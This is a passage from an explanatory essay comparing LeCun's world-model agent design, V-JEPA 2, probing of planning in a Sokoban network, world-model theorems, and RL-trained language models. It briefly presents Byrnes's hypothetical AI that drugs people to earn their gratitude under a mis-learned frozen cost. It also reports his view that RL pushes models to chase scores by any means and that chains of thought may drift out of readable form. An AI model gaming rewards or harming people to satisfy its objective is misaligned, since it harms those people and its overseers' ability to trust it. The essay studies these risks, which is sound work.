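Each $IC_i$ is a built-in drive, and together they form the *intrinsic cost*. A robot's drives could include avoiding damage, a low battery and boredom. LeCun also suggests social drives, such as enjoying people's company and disliking their pain. Designers write the intrinsic cost and learning never changes it, which is meant to stop the agent from drifting into bad behaviour. Each $TC_j$ is part of the critic (the "trainable cost"), which learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

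The configurator chooses the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, so the agent can pursue different goals at different times. LeCun would let the configurator adjust the critic's weights more freely than those of the built-in drives, since the drives may include safety limits.

To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state from memory along with the intrinsic cost that came some time later, and learns to predict the cost from the state. If a robot's battery tends to run out half an hour after it leaves its charger, the critic learns to assign a cost to leaving. LeCun says this resembles critic training in ordinary RL, so his design keeps some RL. The states in memory can also be imagined ones, as in Dreamer.

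### Reacting and planning

The agent has two ways to act, which LeCun compares to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2". In Mode 1, a policy maps the present state straight to an action without consulting the world model. In Mode 2, the actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost:

$$\min_{a[0],\dots,a[T-1]}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}C(s[t]),\qquad s[t+1]=\mathrm{Pred}(s[t],a[t])$$

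$\mathrm{Pred}$ is the world model, $a[t]$ is the action at step $t$, and $T$ is how many steps the agent looks ahead.

Suppose a robot is at position 0 on a track, its charger is at position 3, and its cost after each move is the square of its distance from the charger. It plans two moves. If it stays put, the total cost is 9 + 9 = 18. Before moving, the robot can calculate from its model that lengthening the first move would lower the total at a rate of 12 per unit of distance, and lengthening the second would lower it at a rate of 6. It therefore changes the planned moves to 1.2 and 0.6, which lowers the total to 4.68. A second adjustment of the same kind, also made before the robot moves, gives moves of 1.8 and 0.84 and a total of 1.57.

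When adjustments stop helping, the robot makes the first move, looks at where it is and plans again. Engineers call this *model-predictive control* and have used versions of it since the 1950s, usually with hand-written models and cost functions. In LeCun's design, the agent learns the model and part of the cost function.

This robot can calculate which way to change its plan, whereas MuZero has to try actions in its model to find out which are good. The calculation works only if small changes in an action make small changes in the cost. A fork in the road offers no useful option between left and right, so for such choices LeCun proposes other methods, including the kind of tree search that MuZero uses.

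Mode 2 is slow, and it can plan only one complex task at a time because the agent has only one world model. LeCun therefore proposes that after Mode 2 finds a good action for a state, the agent trains its Mode 1 policy to produce that action directly. The policy can then act without Mode 2 or give Mode 2's next search a good starting point.

Like Dreamer's actor, the Mode 1 policy can become outdated. After a revaluation, it continues to output the old action until the agent plans again from the same situation and retrains the policy.

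### Why the model doesn't predict pixels

Dreamer's model learns partly by reconstructing images, and MuZero's learns only what helps to predict reward, value and policy. LeCun wants neither. His *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) uses one encoder to turn what the agent has seen, $x$, into an abstract description $s_x$, and another to turn what comes next, $y$, into a description $s_y$. A predictor then tries to get from one description to the other, and its error is

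$$E(x,y,z)=D\bigl(s_y,\mathrm{Pred}(s_x,z)\bigr)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two descriptions are. The extra variable $z$ stands for whatever the past leaves open. If $x$ shows a car coming to a fork, $z$ might be 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right. The descriptions can include the car's position and speed and leave out the trees beside the road.

LeCun argues that nobody can accurately predict the movement of every leaf for long, and that trying would take enormous resources. Early video predictors without a variable like $z$ produced blurry images.

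A model trained to predict descriptions can reach zero prediction error without learning anything, if both encoders give the same description of everything. Researchers call this *collapse*. One remedy LeCun favours makes each number in the description vary between examples and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. Training must also limit how much information $z$ can hold, because otherwise $z$ could contain the description that the model is supposed to predict.

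A JEPA's training encourages it to distinguish a salty taste from an equally disgusting bitter one, while MuZero's might not. But unpredictable details can matter too, such as the next card from a shuffled deck, which may decide the game. LeCun suggests also training the model to predict things its designers know are relevant.

For longer plans, LeCun would stack JEPAs. Lower ones would predict the next few moments in detail, and higher ones would predict further ahead in less detail. For a commute to work, the top level might plan to drive to the station and catch a train. Each of these "actions" is a condition for the level below to satisfy, so driving to the station becomes leaving the house, starting the car and so on, down to muscle movements. LeCun doesn't know how the configurator would learn to break up a task like this, and he calls it the most mysterious part of the proposal.

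### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

The closest thing to a test of these ideas is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), from LeCun's former group at Meta. The researchers trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained a network to predict the encoder's description of the missing parts. To prevent collapse, they took the targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, a different remedy from the one LeCun favoured in 2022.

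The descriptions contained a good deal of information about what happens next. With a small classifier trained on them, the system predicted what people in kitchen videos would do next. It scored 39.7 on a measure that allows five guesses, a 44% relative improvement over the previous best model.

Internet video rarely shows which actions caused what, so Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm operated by people. This network predicts the next description from the current description, the arm's pose and the arm's next movement. The training data included both failed and successful attempts, but no rewards or labels for the operators' goals. The team also trained the network to predict two steps ahead from its own output, to reduce the build-up of errors.

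To give the robot a task, the team shows it a picture of the result they want. The planner minimizes

$$\bigl\lVert P(a_{1:T};\,q,\,e)-e_{\text{goal}}\bigr\rVert_1$$

where $q$ is the arm's present pose, $e$ and $e_{\text{goal}}$ are the encoder's descriptions of the present and goal pictures, and $P$ predicts the description after the actions $a_1$ to $a_T$. The double bars add up the absolute differences between the two descriptions. The planner draws many random action sequences, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, draws new sequences similar to them, and repeats this several times. The arm carries out the first action and the planner starts again.

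Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with one ordinary camera and no further training. In three tests of reaching for a point in space, the arm got closer with every step and ended less than 4 centimetres from its target. The system could also pick up unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else.

The team compared it with two other systems, Octo and Cosmos. Octo learns to imitate robot operators. It had already trained on over a million recorded robot movements, and the team trained it further on the same collection of recordings they had used for their own model. Cosmos generates video, and the team used it for planning much as they used their own model. All three were good at reaching, but they differed more when the arm had to handle objects. Each task had only ten trials, too few to measure small differences. Cosmos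 was also untested for this purpose, since the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

People still did the long-range planning. To have the robot pick up an object and place it, they gave it three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the final result. The robot worked toward the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the last for 4, whether or not it had succeeded at each stage. Each action could move the arm at most about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were unusual in the training data.

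The experiment supports LeCun's claim that an agent can learn much of what it needs by watching, and then learn the effects of its actions from relatively little experience. But it leaves much of his architecture untested. V-JEPA 2-AC has no drives, critic or configurator, and it chooses actions only by how close it predicts they will bring it to a goal image. Its network also doesn't change between attempts, so it doesn't learn from its successes or from failures such as dropping a cup.

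The 2026 survey *World Models* presents V-JEPA 2-AC as evidence that this approach can plan for a physical robot without task-specific training or reward. LeCun has left Meta to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to French Tech Journal. AMI Labs says it is building world models that predict abstract representations and ignore unpredictable details, and that agents will use these models to plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". It lists industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare as uses. The company's description of its plans doesn't mention reward or RL.

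### LeCun's case against relying on reward

LeCun objects to RL mainly because it needs so many trials. A self-driving system might have to take corners too fast thousands of times before it learned to slow down, whereas a person already knows enough about physics to expect a skid. He says teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours. Real-world trials are also expensive and sometimes dangerous.

RL needs so many trials partly because a reward is a single number, which gives little information about what went wrong. LeCun (2022) estimates in slides from a talk that human-supplied labels provide 10 to 10,000 bits per example, while predicting missing parts of the input, such as future video frames, provides millions. Many of those millions of bits describe details such as leaves and carpets, though, so the figures don't show how much of the information is useful.

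RL agents also usually receive rewards from an environment whose rules they don't know. To find out how a different action would have changed the reward, they have to try the action or learn to estimate its effect. An agent that contains its own cost function can calculate the effect, as the robot on the track did.

These arguments are strongest against model-free RL. LeCun accepts that model-based RL could need much less experience, but says that reward plays a minor role in it if most of the model's parameters are trained to predict observations. Dreamer fits that description, though its actor still learns by trial and error inside the model. Model-free agents such as BBF have also become more sample-efficient since LeCun wrote, but BBF was tested on Atari games, which are much simpler than driving.

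LeCun leaves open how much an agent can learn by watching. The agent may have to learn some things by exploring. To encourage this, he would add curiosity to the intrinsic cost, so that the agent seeks out situations its model predicts badly.

### What the intrinsic cost should contain

LeCun's paper and public statements present the design as a route to AI that is controllable, kind and empathetic. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that it might be, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem about the intrinsic cost. LeCun lists the drives he wants without explaining how to write them.

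One might have people label situations as good or bad for humans, train a network to reproduce the labels, and freeze it as the intrinsic cost. In Byrnes's example of how this could go wrong, the AI straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin, and in their delirium they thank it repeatedly. If the network has learned to treat gratitude as a sign that people are doing well, it will assign this outcome an extremely low cost, and freezing the network would keep that mistake in place.

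Byrnes adds that the AI wouldn't necessarily set out to do this, much as he isn't trying to get heroin. But LeCun's planner applies the intrinsic cost directly to imagined states, so if the model can predict the scene well enough, the plan could look attractive before the AI has tried anything like it.

Another difficulty is that the intrinsic cost stays fixed while the perception module and world model keep learning. The cost takes their description of the world as input, so a number that once represented pain might later represent something else. One suggestion is to let the world model change only slowly, so that people can check that the cost still works. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture in response to Byrnes's objections.

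Byrnes guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of code, or perhaps a few thousand. Nobody knows what that code is, and he knows of no way to extract it from films of people or from text.

### How the design compares with Byrnes's brain

Byrnes criticizes the design but classes both it and the brain as model-based RL. LeCun says it is closer to optimal control, the branch of engineering that model-predictive control comes from. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the agent has a reward function (the intrinsic cost), a critic that learns from it and a model for choosing actions, but it finds its actions mainly by calculation. V-JEPA 2-AC, by contrast, plans with a model but does no RL.

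| Function | LeCun's architecture | Byrnes's account of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the world | World model, which learns mainly from observation | Cortex, which learns from errors in predicting its input |
| Innate drives | Intrinsic cost, fixed by designers | Steering Subsystem, built by the genome |
| Predicting how good things will be | Critic, which learns from later intrinsic costs | Critic, which learns from innate signals and its own later predictions |
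| Finding a plan | The actor calculates improvements to a sequence of actions | The brain tries one thought after another and keeps those with positive valence |
| Forming a habit | A policy copies the results of planning | The bare thought of an action acquires value |

The two proposals differ most in how plans arise. In Byrnes's account, RL makes thoughts that worked out well more likely to recur. LeCun's actor can start from a poor plan and improve it using the model and the cost, so it doesn't need a history of successful plans. Its policy then learns by copying the improved plan instead of from reward. LeCun's agent should therefore need less trial and error if its model is accurate and its cost changes smoothly.

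Byrnes and LeCun also connect innate drives to learned concepts differently. Byrnes's innate circuits depend on the Thought Assessors' forecasts, while LeCun's intrinsic cost takes the world model's states as direct input. In the Dead Sea experiment, an agent of LeCun's design could predict salt, apply a built-in rule about salt and sodium, and approach the lever at once. However, the rule would have to recognize salt in a representation the agent had learned for itself.

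LeCun roughly maps his modules onto the brain, though he calls the mapping speculative. He places the intrinsic cost in the basal ganglia and the amygdala, whereas Byrnes holds that the amygdala learns from scratch and that innate drives are mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. They agree that people can work through only one complex plan at a time. LeCun attributes this limit to people having a single world model, which the configurator has to set up for each task, while Byrnes attributes it to different thoughts needing the same neurons.

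### Monty, which moves in order to recognize things

In other brain-inspired designs, the terms "model-based" and "model-free" have little to do with reward. The Thousand Brains Project is developing open-source AI based on what it considers the principles of the human neocortex. Its first system, Monty, is named after the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who argued that the mammalian brain gets its power from repeating one basic circuit, the cortical column. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) explains the principles behind Monty and how it works.

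Monty learns the shapes of objects by moving a sensor over them. Its developers have tested it on household objects, where it has to identify each object and its orientation. They use both model-free and model-based policies to choose its movements, and both are meant to help it recognize the object quickly.

Suppose such a system is touching something that could be a mug or a bowl. A model-free policy might follow the edge under the sensor, using only what it senses at that moment. A model-based policy could use the learned shapes of both objects to predict where the mug's handle would be, then move there to check. That movement would be useful because it would distinguish a mug from a bowl, and the system could work this out without a reward.

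Unlike a Q-learner, the edge-following policy doesn't have to store values or learn anything, so it would be model-free only in the sense that it doesn't use a model. The search for the handle involves prediction and planning, but it is RL only if the system learns from reward. Recognizing an object doesn't determine whether it is desirable, so an agent that used Monty to find food would still need something like an innate drive to make the food worth finding.

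## Agents trained without a model that may have learned one

Monty's developers decide which of its policies use a learned model. Programmers don't build a world model into a large neural network that learns from reward alone, but training may still produce something that works like one. The clearest evidence comes from a puzzle game, where researchers have read a network's plans from its memory and changed them.

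### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network that learns the game by model-free RL. It has no separate world model and runs no search program before a move. Its memory carries over from one move to the next, and it updates this memory several times per move. Guez and colleagues found that the repeated updates improved its play.

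Researchers can give such a network more time by making it stand still at the start of a level while it keeps updating its memory. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%, though the benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps. Extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. Without it, the network sometimes pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early and blocked the rest of the level.

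Extra time would help a planner, but it might also help a network that needs several updates to apply complicated rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a DRC network. They say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

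Their network has three layers and updates each one three times per move. Each layer's memory is an 8 × 8 grid like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store a plan square by square. For each square, it might represent the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each direction has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

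To check, they trained *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers. A probe gives each possible value $k$ a score

$$l_k=w_k\cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers for the square and $w_k$ is a list of 32 learned weights. The value with the highest score is the probe's answer. Five lists of 32 weights make only 160 parameters, so the probe is far too small to solve the puzzle itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. They predicted the network's later moves much better than probes that received only the raw board.

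If each answer is drawn as an arrow on its square, the arrows usually form routes from boxes to targets. In Bush and colleagues' examples, several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the network starts with a short route that is blocked and replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers held the network still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, the arrows matched its later moves more closely.

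A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues edited the memory by adding a probe's weights to the numbers for a square:

$$g'=g+w_k$$

The researchers designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for one direction at the start of the long route. The network had to work out the rest of the long route. The table shows how often it then solved the level by the long route, in 200 levels of each type. As a control, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

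| Layer edited | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effect is large except for the box's route in the first layer, where random weights also worked fairly often. Bush and colleagues tested copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could decode a copy's plans, the more extra levels it solved when given more time to compute.

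Three results support the planning interpretation, and the opposite results would have counted against it. The edits changed more than the next move, random weights did not work as well, and the plans changed with extra time. The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, because it comes from selected examples in which a better route replaces a bad one. Nobody has identified where the network represents how good a route is. Arrows that spread through open squares and die out at dead ends could produce the same pictures, and researchers might reasonably disagree about whether to call that a search.

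Sokoban also suits this network unusually well, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small Pac-Man game, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The probes reveal the network's predictions of its own moves and of where the boxes will go as a result. MuZero's model can also predict the result of a move the agent would never choose, but nobody has extracted a predictor like that from DRC. Still, if Bush and colleagues are right, model-free training on reward alone taught the network to choose actions by their predicted consequences, much as a planner does.

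The revaluation test doesn't show whether this network has learned a model. In some examples, the network changes its routes when walls appear or disappear during a level, which the Q-learner in the two rooms could not have done. But the network receives a new input because it sees the change on the board, whereas the Q-learner had to choose at a starting point that looked exactly as before.

### What a policy reveals about the world

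Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent cannot reach a wide range of goals without learning how its world works.

Their proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. The agent can see the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Instead of a reward it receives a goal, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, $n$. The agent chooses its actions from the goal and the history so far, without randomness, and for every goal up to depth $n$ it must satisfy

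$$P(\text{success})\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,P^*(\text{success})$$

where $P^*$ is the best chance that any agent could have and δ (delta) is the failure rate. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible chance is 50%, the agent has to succeed at least 40% of the time.

Richens and colleagues show how to estimate the probability $p$ that an action in one state leads to another, using only the agent's choices. The estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

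$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.7, the error is at most 0.046 if the agent handles goals of depth 201 perfectly. If it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to 0.145. Goals ten times as deep would bring the limit back to 0.046, so even a poor agent reveals an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals.

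In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and the experimenter wants to find out this number. The agent can start by ringing a bell, and then it succeeds if the door opens *at most* $k$ times in ten tries, or it can start by clapping, and then it succeeds if the door opens *more than* $k$ times. The experimenter repeats the offer with different values of $k$ and watches only the first action.

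| $k$ | Chance of success after ringing | Chance of success after clapping | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Clap |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Clap |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Ring |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Ring |

A perfect agent switches from clapping to ringing at 7, so the experimenter estimates the probability as (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. With a hundred tries, it would switch at 70, and the estimate would be 0.695. An agent with a δ of 0.5 is allowed to choose the worse bet when its chance is at least half that of the better one, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving estimates from 0.55 to 0.75. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the experimenter can recover a model of the whole world.

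The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. An agent that must achieve each goal with its next action only has to pick the action most likely to work, and it can do so without estimating how likely that is. For example, if two buttons open a door equally often, pressing either one is optimal whether the door opens 1% or 99% of the time, so the probability can't be inferred from the agent's choice.

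The result from Richens and colleagues also doesn't apply to the Q-learner in the two rooms, because it has only one goal. A policy for a single goal is a list with one action per state. In a world with 20 states and five actions, the list can hold at most about 46 bits of information, far too few to specify precise probabilities for all 100 combinations of state and action. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment*, a post on a related result, measures what can be learned from an optimal policy for one reward function. Richens and colleagues get a full model because they can ask the agent to pursue many goals.

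The researchers tested a simpler version of their method for recovering a model from an agent's behaviour, using a random world of 20 states and five actions. For agents that had learned from 10,000 random steps, the average error in the recovered model fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200. The method worked even though every agent failed some goals completely, which the theorem doesn't allow. But these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it. Because the method had no access to that model, the experiment shows that it can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent trained without a model has one.

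The main objection to the theorem is that an agent can contain a model without using it. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the conditions, and the experimenter could calculate the probabilities from it, although the agent would only be looking up answers. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that the agent plans with the model. Their conference slides, *General agents need world models*, nevertheless claim that there is "no model-free path to AGI". That is true if "model-free" means that nobody could recover a model from the agent's policy, but it doesn't follow if the term refers to how the agent learns or makes decisions.

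The goals in the proof are also unusual. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) points out that they only require the agent to tell which of two events is more likely, not to move around intelligently. An agent that always judges this well must have information about the probabilities, so the conclusion is less surprising than it first appears. The same paper extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can't fully see. There are exceptions. For example, if every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy may not depend on the probabilities.

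Real agents may also fail the competence condition. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent's failures have no such limit, there is a false model of the world in which the same policy performs acceptably, so we can't tell from the policy alone which model is right. The paper suggests that general agents will be near-optimal only around certain critical steps, such as a bottleneck that many routes pass through, and offers guarantees for those parts of the model. Richens and colleagues likewise note that an agent needn't learn about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the limit on the error at depth 201 is also about 0.01, so a perfect agent could treat the outcome as impossible.

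The theorem doesn't cover the Sokoban network, because it has only one kind of goal and acts in an environment where some moves are irreversible. Evidence that this network learned a model has to come from probing and editing it.

### Language models trained by RL

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Developers then train it on selected examples, and increasingly also by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding.

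A simple version has the model write $N$ answers to the same problem. A program gives each answer a reward $R_i$, and training changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-\bar R)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(w_{i,t}\mid w_{i,<t})$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average reward and $\pi(w_{i,t}\mid w_{i,<t})$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$ of answer $i$, given the text before it. The gradient, ∇, is the change in parameters that would increase that probability fastest. If two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, the average is 0.25. Every token in the correct answers then gets a weight of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while every token in the others gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. This method is called a *policy gradient* because it adjusts the policy directly.

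No term in the formula predicts consequences, and there is no separate transition model. The language model learns from answers it actually wrote, whereas Dreamer learns from imagined experience. For these reasons the method is called model-free, which is correct as a description of the RL stage.

But the language model had already learned to predict text before RL began. Text contains a lot of information about consequences, including what happens to a program when someone deletes a line. During its *chain of thought*, the text it writes before answering, the model can try an approach, reach a contradiction and go back. Bush and colleagues compare their network's revised routes to the self-correction of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through RL. If the predicted consequences influence what the language model does next, it is using a learned model to choose actions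 and is therefore model-based in the broad sense.

Arguably, neither "model-based" nor "model-free" fits a language model trained with RL. In MuZero and Dreamer, one function predicts what an action leads to and another proposes actions. A language model uses the same network and the same output for both. After pretraining, the output is a prediction of what a writer would put next. RL then adjusts it toward whatever earns reward, so it becomes partly a prediction and partly a choice of action, with no clear line between the two.

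Researchers can't tell from the written reasoning alone whether the model plans. A chain of thought may read like a search even if something else in the network determines the answer. The method from Sokoban would give better evidence. Researchers could edit an intermediate conclusion, in the text or in the network's internal activity, and see whether the later steps change to fit.

### Byrnes's case for imitation

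Byrnes's minimal definition of model-based RL requires a model, learning from reward, and some use of the two together. A language model trained by RL seems to meet this definition. But Byrnes puts such systems in a different class from brain-like AGI because he thinks most of their ability comes from imitating people, as he argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*.

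Byrnes's clearest example is a language model that completes "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. If someone connects the model to tools, the completion can become a real action toward a goal, but that goal came from text written by people. Byrnes writes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that all of a person's desires come directly or indirectly from the reward function. People put on coats because being cold is unpleasant, while the model plans to put one on because it has learned that people do so when they are cold.

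One of Byrnes's arguments is that RL provides much less information than training to predict text. Marking an answer correct or incorrect provides at most one bit, however long the answer is. If predicting text provided one bit per token, a text of 10,000 tokens would provide 10,000 bits. He cites estimates that RL could use half of the computing power in training and contribute only 0.01% of the information.

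Readers objected that some bits matter more than others. One wrote that it hardly matters whether a model can name the pastry a certain bakery is famous for, while a small change to its goals or reasoning could matter enormously. Another asked why companies would use a fifth or more of their computing power on something so inefficient. Byrnes answered that the change is small but very useful, and that nobody knows a way to get it that takes less computing power, except copying a model that already has it. Pretraining also has diminishing returns. According to another reader, ten times the computing power removes only about 11% of the remaining avoidable error.

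His second argument is about what RL adds. In some studies, a model without RLVR, given up to a thousand attempts, could solve most of the problems that the RL-trained version solved. Another study used interpretability tools and concluded that RL mainly teaches a model *when* to use strategies it already has, such as backtracking or questioning an assumption. Byrnes warns that these studies used older, open models and that their results may not apply to the strongest recent ones.

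Researchers at NVIDIA, however, report that long RL training produced solutions that the original model never found. Byrnes isn't convinced, because a solution can look entirely new even when the original model could already take every step. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in $10^{20}$ attempts, which in practice means never. If RL raises the chance per step to 95%, the model succeeds about 36% of the time.

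Byrnes also notes that chains of thought are still mostly readable. RLVR rewards the final answer and usually does nothing to keep the reasoning in plain language, so he would expect a model that owed most of its ability to RL to drift toward strings that mean nothing to people. One reader replied that the words may have shifted in meaning or may not reflect what produced the answer. Mathematicians, too, use ordinary terms to write down what they first understood without words. Byrnes accepted that some new ways of thinking could develop behind readable text, but not a complete transformation.

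Byrnes points to AlphaZero, which had no human games to copy and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go and chess in training runs of up to 72 hours. By contrast, a language model learns human knowledge by imitation, and RL then adjusts it. Another reader cautioned that Go has properties most fields lack, so AlphaZero may be a poor guide to what RL can do elsewhere. Byrnes said he was only using it to illustrate RL building the knowledge itself.

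The strongest reply to Byrnes is that the source of a model's knowledge doesn't determine how the model uses it. LeCun's proposed agent also learns mostly by observation, and it would still plan. A chain of thought resembles Byrnes's account of the brain, since the model considers one line of reasoning at a time and drops it if it looks bad. But the model has no counterpart to his Steering Subsystem, the innate circuits that judge each thought as it occurs and keep training the brain for life. In RLVR, the reward usually comes from a checker outside the model, after the model finishes an answer, and only during training. This difference seems a better reason than imitation for putting the model and the brain in different classes, though the distinction then depends on his disputed claim that an AGI has to keep learning after its release.

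### Ability and algorithm

According to a summary posted under *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* in early 2026, Byrnes thinks that benchmarks and "book smarts" obscure large gaps in language models' ability to plan over long periods and carry out plans without help. In the later discussion about imitation, he says people can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He calls this an opinion and says he isn't defending it there.

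By the time of that discussion, language models had produced new results on well-known open problems in mathematics, and Byrnes mentions the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. These results make it hard to claim that the models can't sustain long, original reasoning, at least where they can check their work. They are weaker evidence against his claim about planning in messier settings, such as starting a company. Byrnes replies that mathematicians already have the background to understand the new proofs quickly, so the models haven't built a new body of theory. That is a narrower claim than saying that language models can't plan over long periods, and it is compatible with much more capable systems.

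We can't tell from a new proof which algorithm produced it. The system might have searched through many approaches, used good learned intuition to combine familiar techniques, or done both. The same is true when a system completes a long programming task alone. Such results can refute Byrnes's claims about ability, but they don't show that the system is a model-based reinforcement learner, just as the Sokoban network's high scores didn't show that it was planning.

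Comparing the same model before and after RL is more informative about the algorithm. A colleague of one of the readers summarized such research as showing that training after pretraining changes little in a model overall and that its predictions on ordinary text stay close to the originals. This supports Byrnes's view that RL makes a small adjustment, though a small adjustment could still turn a predictor into a planner. Editing a model's internal plans would directly test whether it does.

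Byrnes suggests a test of his own view. Some people expect language models to master any subject with checkable answers, even one far from anything people have thought about. Byrnes hadn't seen this demonstrated when he wrote, and he considered the question open. If RL produced such mastery with almost nothing to imitate, his account of where the ability comes from would be wrong for that case. That result still wouldn't show whether the system looked ahead or had learned very good habits.

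The balance between imitation and RL also affects how such a system behaves. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* had been surprised that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become so capable while remaining friendly. The interview also covered RLVR as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, which means choosing actions for their results. Byrnes thinks imitation gives models a roughly human character, including human faults, while RL teaches them to pursue a high score by any available means. He expects more RL to dilute whatever niceness they have learned from people, and he thinks it a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of RL has already caused obvious problems.
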